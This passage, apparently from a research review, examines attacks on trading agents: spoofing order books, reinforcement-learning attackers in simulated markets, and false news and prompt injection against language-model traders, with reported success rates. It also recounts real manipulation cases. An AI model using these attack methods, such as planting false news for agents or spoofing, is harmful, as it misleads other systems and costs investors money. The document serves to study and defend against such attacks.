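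The forecaster's response to new orders is partly justified, because those orders carry real information. When the researchers grouped millions of real events by type, the average forecast and the average outcome were in the same direction in 97 percent of the groups with a clear effect. A forecaster that ignored new orders would be harder to spoof but less accurate.

### From a wrong forecast to a loss

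Neither Goldblum and colleagues nor Nehemya and colleagues measured what a victim would lose. Their counts of wrong forecasts, like Faghan and colleagues' counts of changed actions, are a poor guide to losses. Suppose a model correctly predicts nine moves of 1 cent and one of 20 cents, and a trader earns 29 cents per share by following it. If an attack reverses the nine small forecasts, accuracy falls to 10 percent, but the trader still earns 11 cents. If it reverses only the large one, accuracy is still 90 percent, but the trader loses 11 cents.

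The trading rule matters too. Nehemya and colleagues write that any accuracy above 50 percent can support a profitable strategy, but this claim ignores trading costs. If every price move is 0.05 percent and the forecast is right 67 percent of the time, a trade earns an average of 0.017 percent before costs. A cost of 0.02 percent per trade would make the strategy lose money even without an attack. A reinforcement-learning policy might also have other inputs that contradict the forecast, but neither study connected its forecaster to such a policy.

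Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Gallagher and colleagues used FGSM to alter the inputs of models trained on share prices from 2006 to 2018. In a backtest, profits fell steadily as the alterations grew, and moderate alterations led to losses of about 200,000 dollars. It is hard to judge how serious that loss was without knowing the starting capital and the size of each trade.

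A successful attack may not cost the victim money, since an agent that always predicts "up" will make money in a rising market. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) makes the same point about traders built on language models. The attacker can choose the trade, but whether it makes or loses money depends on how the market moves. To profit, the attacker needs capital and a position of its own.

Goldblum and colleagues estimated that each attack cost the attacker less than one dollar on average, because trades rarely reached the false orders within a minute and prices rose about as often as they fell. This estimate leaves out fees, and individual losses can be large even when the average is close to zero. In a real market, false buy orders are also most likely to fill when the price is falling, so the attacker would tend to buy shares that are losing value.

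*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* includes this risk in the spoofer's calculation. Its authors, Fabre and Challet, consider a trader who wants to sell a small quantity q and places a much larger false buy order, Q, to push the price up. Leaving out fees, the expected profit is roughly:

q × (increase in the chance that the real order fills) × (saving per share if it does) − Q × (chance that the false order fills) × (loss per share when selling again)

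Suppose a trader wants to sell 100 shares, and a false order for 5,000 raises the chance of selling at a better price by 10 percentage points. If the better price is worth 2 cents more per share, the expected gain is 20 cents. If the false order has a 0.1 percent chance of filling, and the trader would lose 3 cents per share when it did, the expected loss is 15 cents, so spoofing is profitable on average. If the chance of filling is 0.2 percent, the expected loss is 30 cents, which exceeds the gain.

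Fabre and Challet estimated these chances with a small neural network trained on bitcoin and ether orders from the exchange Coinbase. In their network, large orders near the best price moved the forecast most, the opposite of what Goldblum and colleagues' averaging formula would produce. They found that 31 percent of large orders over four days in December had the size and placement to spoof the market, though this does not mean that the orders were spoofs.

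The estimate also assumes that the price would respond to a false order as it has to similar orders in the past. The network learned those responses from a mixture of honest and possibly dishonest orders, and it can't show how other traders would react if someone used the strategy repeatedly.

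## Simulated markets in which the attacker must trade

Recorded order books leave out other traders' reactions and the attacker's costs, so some researchers have built artificial markets that include both. In these markets, an attacker can influence its victim only by placing orders like everyone else.

### How a market simulator works

In ABIDES, an open-source simulator that Balch helped to develop, one program acts as the exchange and the others as traders. Each trader runs at its own times, reads the market data and sends orders or cancellations. The traders include a single market maker, noise traders, which act at random, and momentum traders, which buy after the price rises and sell after it falls.

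An order book might offer 300 shares at 100.02 and 400 at 100.03. In a replay experiment, an attacker who buys the 300 shares has no effect on the next recorded price. In a simulator, the purchase removes those shares from the book and raises the best ask to 100.03. A momentum trader may then buy as well, and the market maker may raise its quotes. The attacker has spent 30,006 on shares that could lose value.

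A researcher can also run the same simulated day twice, with and without the attacker, while keeping everyone else's random choices the same, so that any difference between the runs is due to the attacker. Real markets don't allow this comparison. However, the other traders in the simulation respond only as programmed.

### Three trading agents and one attacker

Ataiefard and Hemmati trained three victim agents in ABIDES for *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*. The baseline agent is a single actor-critic network. The ensemble agent takes each action from whichever of three actor-critic algorithms is performing best. The third agent, from an industrial partner, has a similar design with confidential improvements. Each agent's inputs are its own cash and holdings, the ten best prices on each side of the book with their sizes, and three indicators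 calculated from past prices.

The attacker is another actor-critic agent. It starts each day with as much money as the victim and can't edit any data. The researchers trained it against victims that had already finished learning, so the victims could not adapt. Its reward is:

α × (its cash + a term for the change in the value of its shares) + |change in the probability the victim gives its chosen action|

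The constant α sets how much the attacker's own money counts. The second term is 0.30 if an order lowers the victim's probability from 0.70 to 0.40, but it is the same if the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.70, or if the victim switches to a more profitable action. Ataiefard and Hemmati write that the reward also takes the victim's losses into account, but the printed formula has no term for them.

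They tested each victim for 50 simulated days in each of three market configurations, which came with the simulator and contain different mixes of background traders.

| Victim | Market | Average reward, no attack | Average reward, attacked | Fall in victim's returns | Attacker's loss of its own portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.541 | −0.484 | 83% | 16% |
| Baseline | 2 | 0.318 | −1.093 | 95% | 14% |
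| Baseline | 3 | 0.332 | −1.146 | 86% | 20% |
| Ensemble | 1 | 0.727 | −0.051 | 74% | 29% |
| Ensemble | 2 | 0.611 | −0.823 | 75% | 28% |
| Ensemble | 3 | 0.698 | −0.983 | 74% | 21% |
| Industrial | 1 | 0.598 | −0.291 | 71% | 38% |
| Industrial | 2 | 0.919 | −1.094 | 64% | 39% |
| Industrial | 3 | 0.859 | −0.432 | 66% | 43% |

Across all nine combinations, the average reward fell from 0.623 to −0.711, a drop far too large to be luck. But the experiment did not include a trader that spends the same budget at random, so it shows that the attacker's presence hurt the victims but does not establish whether its learned strategy contributed.

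The drop in the victim's reward also depended on the mix of background traders. For all three victims, it was smallest in the first market, at 0.78 to 1.03, compared with 1.29 to 2.01 in the other two.

As in the replay experiments, the size of the change in a victim's decisions poorly predicted the harm. The attacker changed the industrial agent's action probabilities by an average of only 16 percent in the second market, the smallest change of the nine, yet that agent's reward fell the most.

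The size of the financial loss is uncertain because two measures seem to conflict. The baseline and ensemble agents' reward is the change in portfolio value, so a negative average reward should mean that the agent lost money and its returns fell by more than 100 percent, but the reported falls are 74 to 95 percent. Averaging percentages over days with very different profits could produce this gap, but Ataiefard and Hemmati don't explain it.

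### What the attack cost

Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the attack was cheap and that the attacker used 428 percent less budget than the baseline victim. They get this figure by dividing the victim's average loss of 87.94 percent by the attacker's 16.66 percent and subtracting one. But these percentages aren't directly comparable, because the victim's is a share of its profit and the attacker's is a share of its starting capital.

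Unless its victims were extraordinarily profitable, the attacker lost much more than they did. Suppose the attacker and the baseline agent each start with 100,000, and the agent would normally make 2,000 in a day. The attack would cost the agent about 1,760 and the attacker 16,660. The agent would lose more than the attacker only if its normal profit exceeded 19 percent of its capital in one day. For the industrial agent, the threshold is 60 percent.

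An attacker might still accept such a loss to drive a competitor out of the market, or because it holds another position that gains from the disruption. The experiment includes neither motive, so it shows that an attacker can harm a rival at a large loss to itself, but not that it can profit from the attack.

### Why the victims lost

Only 10 to 18 percent of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the attacker. The share would have been much higher if the attacker had simply been selling them overpriced shares. Ataiefard and Hemmati infer from this and from the attacker's high rewards that the attacker works indirectly, by making the order book unlike the ones the victims saw in training, so that they trade badly.

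This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the attacker's trades move the price and use up orders the victim would have traded with. The victim may then buy the same shares from someone else at a higher price and lose money without misreading anything. The attacker's high rewards don't show which explanation is right, because it is rewarded for any change in the victim's probabilities, including harmless ones.

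To find out, the researchers could make the victim repeat its undisturbed decisions in the attacked market. Any loss that remained would come from worse prices, and the rest of the original loss from misled decisions. They could also measure how much the attacked order books differ from those in the training data.

### Whether the attacker is really an outsider

Ataiefard and Hemmati call the attack gray-box. The attacker doesn't know the victim's code, network design, weights or training method, but it knows the market state and the victim's decisions, which they say are public on many trading platforms.

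At every step of the experiment, the attacker receives the inputs to the victim's policy, the action the victim chose and the profit from that action. This is much more than an outsider could learn from an anonymous order book. Even an outsider who had identified the victim's orders would not see its decisions to wait, since waiting produces no order.

Calculating the reward requires even more access, because the researchers need the victim's exact action probabilities for the order book both with and without the attacker's order. In a live market, only one of those two books exists, and nobody outside the victim's firm sees the probabilities.

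The attacker therefore has no access to the network's internals but can observe its responses in great detail. A rival firm probably could not observe them so closely, though someone with a working copy of the agent could. An outsider could try to train the attacker on an imitation of the victim, as Faghan and colleagues proposed, but Ataiefard and Hemmati did not test this.

### How much damage random orders do

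Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, let an attacker see only the anonymous order book and compared the attacker with a trader who places random orders. His simulated market has one market maker and 40 investors, half of whom only buy and half of whom only sell.

The attacker trains a simple model to predict the next price move, then uses FGSM to find which quantities in the book to raise or lower to make that prediction wrong. To raise a bid quantity, it adds a bid for one lot, the smallest order in this market. It can't remove other people's bids, so where FGSM would lower a bid quantity, it instead adds a one-lot sell order at the ask price on the same level of the book. It ignores any price changes in the FGSM output. The random trader places orders in the same way, but chooses between buying and selling at random.

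Miot simulated a million trading rounds for each version of the market. The market maker's average profit was 177,000 without the random trader or the attacker. It fell to 71 percent of that with the random trader and to 67 percent with the attacker. The median profit fell less, to 95 and 92 percent respectively. Most of the damage therefore came from the extra orders, not from the attacker's calculations.

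When Miot altered the prediction model's inputs directly, calculated changes caused far more errors than random changes of the same size. Much of that advantage disappeared once the attacker had to turn the changes into orders, which suggests that experiments on recorded data may overstate how much calculated changes outperform random ones.

The attacker also lost about 50,000 on average. The investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000, a total improvement of about 80,000 across 40 investors, so most of the money the attacker and the market maker lost seems to have gone to the investors.

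The market maker in this simulation is unusually easy to manipulate. It raises both of its quotes by 10 percent if the book holds slightly more bids than asks, and lowers them by 10 percent if it holds slightly fewer. With a best bid of 100 and a best ask of 101, a single lot can determine whether its own bid is 104.50 or 85.50. Few real market makers would quote like this, and researchers have since trained market makers to withstand hostile markets. Even against this market maker, Miot's attacker did little better than chance and could not make a profit.

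### Spoofing traders who learn from the order book

A spoofer tries to profit by misleading many traders at once instead of one chosen victim. Wang and Wellman modelled this in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, with some traders who ignore the order book and others who learn from it. In a longer study with the same title, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) measured what each group gained or lost.

Their market trades one asset whose true value fluctuates around a fixed average. Each trader sees a noisy estimate of that value. The traders who ignore the book set their prices from this estimate and their own need for the asset. The learners also use recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid at price P will be filled:

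chance = (filled bids at or below P + sell orders at or below P) / (the same total + unfilled bids at or above P)

A learner then chooses the bid with the highest value of (what the asset is worth to the learner − P) × chance.

Suppose the asset is worth 110 to a learner. At a price of 100, the recent record has six filled bids, two sell orders and two unfilled bids, so the estimated chance of a bid being filled is 8/10 and the expected gain is 8. At 103, the chance is 95 percent and the expected gain is 6.65, so the learner bids 100. A spoofer then places eight bids at 101 and withdraws them unfilled. The estimated chance at 100 falls to 8/18, or 44 percent, and the expected gain falls to 4.4. The record for 103 hasn't changed, so the learner raises its bid to 103.

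The simulated spoofer keeps a false order for 200 units just below the best bid. Each side of the book normally holds far less, about 12 units in a market of 28 traders and 30 units in a market of 65. Whenever the best bid changes, the spoofer replaces its order before anyone else can act, so the order never fills.

In each setting, Wang and colleagues compared 20,000 pairs of runs that were identical except for the spoofing. Spoofing raised prices in every setting. On average, the learners together lost 184 in the smaller market and 238 in the larger one, while the other traders gained 19 and 40. The net losses were about 0.9 and 0.5 percent of the greatest total gain that trading could have produced, so the average harm was small.

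The spoofer's profit was smaller still. The researchers measured it with a trader who buys one unit at a price below the asset's average value, waits 1,000 steps and sells above that value. This makes money even without manipulation, because prices tend to return to the average. With spoofing during the wait, the average profit rose from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one.

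Spoofing thus added only about 4 per trade, and that figure assumes the false order could never fill. An unwanted purchase that lost 100 would cancel the gain from more than 20 successful spoofs. A spoofer with more units to sell could earn more, but its own sales would push the price back down.

### How the traders adapted

In a further test, Wang and colleagues let the traders respond to the spoofer. Each could choose among seven strategies that ignore the order book and four that learn from it. They looked for an equilibrium, in which no trader could do better by switching strategies if the others kept theirs.

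With a spoofer present, fewer traders learned from the order book, but in most settings some still did, because the information was worth more to them than what they lost to spoofing. Spoofing usually lowered the traders' total gains, yet those gains generally stayed higher than in markets where nobody could use the book. Ignoring the order book is therefore an effective defence against spoofing, but traders can lose more by ignoring it than they would to the spoofer.

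Wang and colleagues also tried hiding the order book's best price levels from everyone, which made spoofing less profitable and reduced its effect on prices. The book usually remained useful to learners when one or two levels were hidden, but when four were hidden, many switched to strategies that ignore it, particularly when the asset's value changed sharply.

Searching for an equilibrium makes these results depend less on the designer's choice of traders, because strategies that perform badly drop out. The results still depend on that choice to some extent, because traders can choose only from the strategies on the list. In two of the 18 settings without spoofing, every trader chose to ignore the order book, so a spoofer would have had nobody to deceive. Learners tended to reinforce one another's mistakes when they were in the majority, which increased the price error, but the other traders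 partly corrected it when learners were in the minority.

### Trading algorithms that learn to spoof

The manipulator may itself be a learning agent whose owner never intended it to spoof. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out when a market maker's most profitable strategy includes spoofing.

The simulation represents other traders by the rates at which their orders arrive, measured on Nasdaq in April 2023. Market orders to sell Apple shares arrived 0.18 times a second when the order book was fairly balanced, and 0.61 when asks were more than twice as large as bids. A market maker who wants to buy can therefore place a large sell order to tilt the book, then place a bid and expect it to fill sooner.

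The market maker in the model can place only ordinary orders. The researchers count it as spoofing when the market maker places a large limit order and then, at the next step, a limit order on the other side. For every stock they examined, the best strategy included spoofing if the market maker was sufficiently willing to hold unwanted stock. Under that strategy, the market maker spoofed less readily when the spread was narrow, and never when it was zero. Sometimes the market maker even benefits if the large order fills, because it can quickly reverse the trade at a profit.

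The paper measures rates in books that had become lopsided for any reason, so other traders may respond differently to a false order. It states that more shares are sold when the book is heavy with asks, but in its figures the opposite is true for two of the six stocks. For Microsoft, sell orders arrive at a rate of 0.352 a second when the book is balanced and 0.475 when it is ask-heavy, but their average size falls from 46 to 21 shares, so the number of shares sold falls from about 16 to 10 a second. Tesla shows the same pattern. In those stocks, tilting the book may help a trader fill a small order but not a large one.

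Cartea and colleagues derive the best strategy mathematically, so their result applies to an algorithm that finds it. An algorithm with limited and noisy data might never find that strategy.

### How hard manipulation is to discover

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested this with a different kind of manipulation, which uses real trades and no false orders. They trained a DDPG agent that has to begin and end with no shares, so it can profit only by moving the price. After a trade of size v, the price changes by:

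lasting change = 0.0001 × |v|^0.1, upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale

Under this rule, small trades move the price almost as much as large ones. Buying one unit at each of 20 steps raises the price by 0.0020, while buying 20 units at once raises it by only 0.00013. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything in one trade. But each trade also has a temporary cost of 0.0003v², so the strategy is profitable only if the trades are small.

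After 500 training episodes, the agent bought gradually for 20 steps and sold at the last one. In 1,000 test runs, it made a statistically significant average profit of 0.0005 at both low and medium volatility. At a high volatility based on Microsoft's share price in 2018, neither the agent nor even a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market rules made a statistically significant profit.

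The opportunity is hard to detect because results vary so much between runs. If the true profit is 0.0005 and results vary as much as the agent's did at high volatility, a trader would need about 30,000 attempts for the average profit to be two standard errors above zero. The researchers assume that an attempt lasts 0.39 of a trading day, so this would take about 47 years.

At medium volatility, the agent learned from less data than a rival method needed. The rival method was given the correct form of the price rule but had to estimate its parameters. It lost money on average after learning from 500 simulated orders and roughly broke even with 5,000. At low volatility, it beat the agent after learning from 5,000 orders.

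Practice in a real market would be expensive. The largest permitted trade, 15 units, has a temporary cost of 0.0675, or 135 times the profit the agent eventually earned from a whole run. A simulator avoids this expense, but the agent then learns to exploit the simulator's price rule, which a real market may not follow.

The agent's buy-then-sell pattern is partly a product of the simulation's design. The reward, as printed, counts the value of shares bought as a gain, which encourages buying, and the rules force the agent to sell everything at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the term for shares bought, the agent sold first instead. The market also contains no other traders who might notice the pattern and trade against it.

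### When a real order book is open to spoofing

In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet estimated that 31 percent of large bitcoin orders could have worked as spoofs. Unlike Wang and colleagues' simulation, their analysis includes the risk that someone fills the false order. In the earlier example, a false order for 5,000 shares brings an expected gain of 20 cents, but the spoofer loses 150 dollars if it fills, so spoofing is profitable only if the chance of a fill is below 0.13 percent. The orders that move the forecast most are those near the best price, which are also the most likely to fill, so a spoofer must be able to cancel faster than others can trade.

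The risk of a fine lowers the spoofer's profit further. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) subtract the expected fine from the spoofer's gains and find that the spoofer relies less on false orders as the fine rises. With a 0.1 percent chance of a fill, the spoofer in the example earns 5 cents on average. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100,000 fine would cost 10 cents on average, enough to make the spoof unprofitable.

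## Experiments with false news and data given to language-model traders

Unlike spoofing, spreading false news takes no trading capital, but it directly affects only agents that read text. Many newer trading agents do, because they rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on text to predict the next word. At each step, the agent's software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, recent prices, the agent's holdings and the latest news. The model outputs an order, such as a purchase of 50 shares. Some agents can also call tools, which are programs that fetch data or place trades.

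Most of these models were not trained on trading rewards. One exception is FLAG-Trader. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes it as combining language-model reasoning with reinforcement learning.

Some findings about language-model traders could also apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Both usually base their orders partly on a record of their own holdings, as Huang's agent does, so a false record could mislead either. Findings about the wording of news don't apply to an agent that reads only prices. FGSM, an attack used on reinforcement-learning agents, can't be run directly on most commercial language models because it requires the model's weights, which their developers keep private.

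### Corrupting one part of the system at a time

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested two types of agent on recorded prices for about 100 Nasdaq stocks. An adaptive agent chooses for itself which tools to call and when. A procedural agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each started with 5,000 dollars and traded for one month, October, without fees or slippage. The researchers corrupted one part of the system in each test:

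| What the attacker corrupted | Adaptive agent's return, before and after | Procedural agent's return, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| News and social-media posts | 11.59% → 5.26% | Not reported → 5.83% |
| The agent's instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| The stored history of trades | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| The current record of holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

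The adaptive agent earned 7.81 percent without news and 11.59 percent with genuine news, but the genuine news also more than doubled its volatility. The agent did worse with false stories than with no news.

The procedural agent returned 5.83 percent when given false news. Yan and colleagues conclude that it resisted the false news, since this return was close to the clean baseline, but the only baseline in that comparison is the adaptive agent's. The undisturbed procedural agent earned about 1 percent in the other tests, so false news may have raised its return, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

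The smaller differences could be due to chance. The results list the undisturbed procedural agent twice, with similar returns but volatilities of 9.3 and 5.7 percent, and they have no error bars. They also understate the harm because trades were free. Reversing the adaptive agent's instructions increased its trades from 47 to 391, which would have been expensive in a real market.

In another test, a price tool falsely showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60 percent in a day. The adaptive agent used 78 percent of its cash to buy 14 shares that appeared to cost 1,900 dollars in total. At the next day's prices, the same shares cost about 4,930 dollars, nearly all of its starting capital. The agent then sold everything, and a day later its reasoning still included the nine Apple shares it no longer owned. Comparing the prices with the previous day's would have exposed this attack,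 so the test is weak evidence about subtler ones.

### When a false record raised the return

In the test that raised the adaptive agent's return to 9.83 percent, the false record always showed that the agent owned none of a particular stock, so it kept buying more. Its largest holding rose from an average of 26 percent of the portfolio to 44 percent, and at one point reached 63 percent. Volatility and drawdown also rose.

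Suppose an agent wants 20 percent of its money in a stock, but its record of that holding always shows zero, so it keeps buying. After four purchases, 80 percent of its money is in the stock. If the price then rises or falls by 10 percent, the agent gains or loses 8 percent of its money instead of 2. The same fault can therefore raise or lower the agent's returns, depending on which way the price moves.

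The procedural agent kept selling shares because its false record always showed that it owned some. The simulation allowed short selling, so the agent built up short positions worth more than six times its capital. Prices rose, and its $5,000 shrank to about $1,930. In a falling market, the same false record could have produced a large profit. A real broker would probably have demanded more collateral or closed the positions before they grew so large.

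The Sharpe ratio can also mislead when it is the only measure. The procedural agent had a ratio of 1.98, normally a good score, in the month it lost 61 percent. This is probably because the ratio uses the average return per period, which can be positive even when the account has lost most of its value. For example, an account that falls by 90 percent and then triples has an average return of 55 percent per period but has lost 70 percent of its money.

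A better test of robustness would compare the agent's holdings with those it would have chosen from correct data. It would also report the largest position and the drawdown alongside the return.

### False information against false instructions

*Fake News, Real Crashes*, by Wang and Saxena, compares two ways to mislead an agent through its news feed: false information about a company, and text telling the agent to ignore its instructions (prompt injection). The main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, to follow price trends in 15 US stocks. All trading was simulated (paper trading).

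An attack succeeded if the agent's action or number of shares differed from its decision without the attack.

| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| An invented event | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim about sentiment | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
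| All attempts to override the instructions | 13.8% |

The agent has instructions to use news, so false news can change its decision without contradicting them. Random variation does not explain the result, because when the researchers repeated 150 decisions without adding anything, none changed. They did not test whether harmless extra text would also change decisions.

Prompt injection can succeed more often than the 13.8 percent figure suggests. That figure includes attempts to misuse tools that the agent did not have, and without those the rate is 16.2 percent. The attempts were also simple. Wang and Saxena cite tests on general-purpose agents in which more sophisticated injections succeeded 63 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. The low rate does not contradict Yan and colleagues' result, because their attacker rewrote the agent's real instructions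 instead of adding text to its news.

The 3,750 tests of false information cover only 15 market situations, one per stock on a single day, with each of 25 texts tested ten times in each situation. Two invented events changed the decision for all 15 stocks every time. Treating each stock as one observation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 78 to 100 percent for the share of stocks whose decision would change.

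*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a lower success rate, 26.67 percent, for subtly altered news about bitcoin. The false versions had to stay close to the original stories, which makes them harder to notice but limits what they can claim. However, this attacker had more access, since it could also change the agent's prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence. False items made up 69 percent of the news the agent retrieved. The agent was harder to mislead when it could compare the news with price history.

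### What makes a false story work

The effect depended as much on what the agent already planned to do as on the story. Invented indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent planned to wait, but 12 percent when it planned to buy. The indicators pointed to buying, so they had less to change when the agent already planned to buy. However, each plan applied to a different group of stocks, so other differences between the companies may have contributed.

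When the agent already owned the stock, none of the attacks changed its decision to sell. False bad news could only support that decision, so this result is not evidence of robustness.

Signs of credibility also mattered in one test, where removing either the source attribution or the urgent wording reduced an invented event's success rate from 100 percent to zero. The test used one stock and five repetitions per version, and the finding may not hold for other agents. When Wang and Saxena gave three newer models an unsourced report of an investigation into a company whose shares they held, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time.

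Instructing the agent to trade conservatively rather than aggressively reduced the attacks' average success rate on five stocks from 70 to 28 percent, but the effect varied by stock. The rate fell to zero for three stocks and from 100 to 70 percent for Amazon, but rose from 50 to 70 percent for Tesla. The agent mostly ignored false news that named a different company.

In a test on three stocks, an invented event changed the model's decision every time, even when the researchers added up to 240 other headlines. Those headlines were general market news, so it is unclear whether a genuine report contradicting the false one would have helped.

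### What a longer campaign did to the account

*Fake News, Real Crashes* also followed six stocks over two months, with 10,000 dollars of capital and 10,000 dollars of borrowing power for each. Repeated false good news left the account with an average of 1,309 dollars more than without the attack. Micron accounted for most of that gain, and the average for the other five stocks was 590 dollars. The largest drawdown grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

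Repeated false bad news cost an average of 309 dollars but reduced the largest drawdown by 4.1 points, because the agent spent more time out of the market. As with the false record of holdings, an investor who looked only at the return might prefer the agent controlled by an attacker.

### Larger models and teams of models

Larger models resisted some attacks. Five of the strongest texts succeeded on average 65 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44 percent against GPT-4o and 45 percent against GPT-5. Invented indicators never misled GPT-4o, probably because they contradicted the real ones in its prompt, but invented events changed 93 percent of its decisions. GPT-5 was misled more often by invented indicators (60 percent) than by invented events (43 percent). These tests used only five stocks, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

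When the researchers presented false text as an ordinary headline, it changed 46 percent of the decisions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, but it changed none when they explicitly marked it as adversarial. A benchmark that labels its attacks can therefore make a vulnerable model look immune.

Some agents divide the work among several copies of a model. On eight stocks, false information changed 75 percent of a single model's decisions and 74 percent of decisions made after three copies acting as analysts had debated. It changed 9 percent when three analysts worked separately and another model combined their reports before a trader acted. The false story still appeared in the analysts' reports in both teams. The debating analysts seem to have adopted it as a shared conclusion, while the trader in the other team received a more cautious summary.

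A team that ignored all dramatic news would also achieve this large reduction. The study did not test whether the tested team would still act on a similar story that was true. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* (2026) studies analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers separately, with different attacks for each role.

### Whether published designs check their sources

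Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for language-model traders. None of the papers describes recording where a news item came from or requiring a second source before the agent acts. Wang and Saxena gave eight of them partial credit for other protections, such as combining several signals or using curated data.

The ratings are based on what the papers describe, which may differ from what the software does. For the seven designs with released code, ratings based on the code matched those based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases. None of the seven releases enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. None could send orders to a broker either, so anyone using them for real trading would have to add a broker connection and could add limits at the same time.

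### Whether a person would have believed the story

None of these experiments tested human traders with the same false news, so they cannot show that language models are more easily fooled than people. A human investor might also sell after reading a convincing report of a chief executive's arrest.

Wang and Saxena came closest to comparing the models with human investors by replaying four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In one, a false press release about the technology company Emulex led many investors to sell in 2000, erasing 2.2 billion dollars of its market value in 16 minutes. All three models made the same mistake, selling their whole position every time they read the release.

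The models differed more on the other hoaxes. Given a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek sold in 99 percent of cases and Gemini in 90 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna almost always held its shares, usually because the report needed confirmation.

A model may recognise an old hoax from its training data, which weakens tests that replay one. Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases after reading the false 2013 post about an attack on the White House, and most of its other replies mentioned the real incident or called the post a hoax. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96 percent of cases.

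In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways that human readers cannot see but language models still process. According to *Fake News, Real Crashes*, one day of these headlines reduced a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Earlier, IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* described how changing a word or two in a quoted post could mislead models that predict share prices.

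### When many agents read the same headline

False news can also harm an agent that never reads it, if enough other agents trade on it. Wang and Saxena measured how often the three models sold in different situations, then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents followed those patterns. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes.

Without the agents, a false headline lowered the price by 0.1 percent. With 200 agents following DeepSeek's pattern, the price fell at least 5 percent below the asset's true value in 92 percent of runs. With 400, it did so in every run, and the largest fall in each run averaged 9.6 percent. Those 400 agents held a total of 120,000 shares. A single seller who sold the same number over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6 percent, so the speed of the agents' selling caused much of the fall.

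The result depends on how closely the agents act together. When each agent had its own decision interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs, but 600 caused one in 97 percent. Doubling the demand from traders who buy when the price is below its true value prevented every crash with 200 agents, but none with 400. Real markets are deeper than the simulated one, and the number of agents needed for a crash rose roughly in proportion to the market's depth.

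## What has happened in real markets

People and programs have also acted on misleading data in real markets. One of four documented cases involved trades that exploited a weak program. The others involved deceptive orders, a false news post and a faulty official data feed. None of the known victims was a reinforcement-learning agent, but in two of the cases the systems that reacted are unknown.

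| Case | What was misleading | Who or what acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 2007–2008 | Small real trades that moved a market maker's quotes | A program with fixed rules |
| Futures markets, 2011 | Large orders that the trader meant to cancel | Other traders' programs, of unknown design |
| US markets, April 2013 | A false post about an attack on the White House | An unknown mix of people and programs |
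| New York, June 2024 | Faulty price limits, then an absurd last price | Mainly people ordering through brokers |

### A program that gave every trade the same weight

In late 2007 and early 2008, Timber Hill used a program to make markets in thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) explains the program's weakness. Whenever someone bought from it, the program raised both its buying and selling prices, however few shares had changed hands and even if most of its sell order was still unfilled. When someone sold to it, it lowered both prices.

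Two day traders who didn't know each other noticed the pattern. Each bought a fairly large number of shares at the program's normal price, made a series of small purchases that each raised the quotes, and then sold everything back to the program at the higher price. They also did the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price.

Suppose the program bids 100, asks 101 and moves both prices by 0.50 after every trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then makes five purchases of 10 shares each, at prices rising from 101.50 to 103.50. The total cost is 106,125, and the program now bids 103. If the program buys 350 shares at a time, the trader sells all 1,050 shares at 103, 102.50 and 102 and receives 107,625, a profit of 1,500. The five small purchases account for 2.50 of the 3.00 rise in the bid.

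Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 such rounds and the other with 30. Most rounds took a few minutes. The traders' gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, or about 5,500 kroner a round, and they occasionally lost money. The method depended on speed and thinly traded shares, because an order from anyone else could break the sequence.

Timber Hill's program had accurate data throughout, but it wrongly treated a purchase of 10 shares as if it carried as much information as a purchase of 1,000. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned to exploit a similar weakness in its simulated market.

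A learned market maker could have the same flaw. A policy that overreacts to small trades may look harmless in a backtest if nobody in the training data is trying to exploit its quotes.

Judge Tønder argued in the dissenting opinion that a person who priced shares this way would soon see the losses and stop. The program carried on for months because its operators didn't notice. A trained policy that no longer updates would also keep making the same mistake until someone noticed. A policy that keeps learning might correct itself, but a manipulator could then try to teach it new mistakes.

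### Large orders placed to be cancelled

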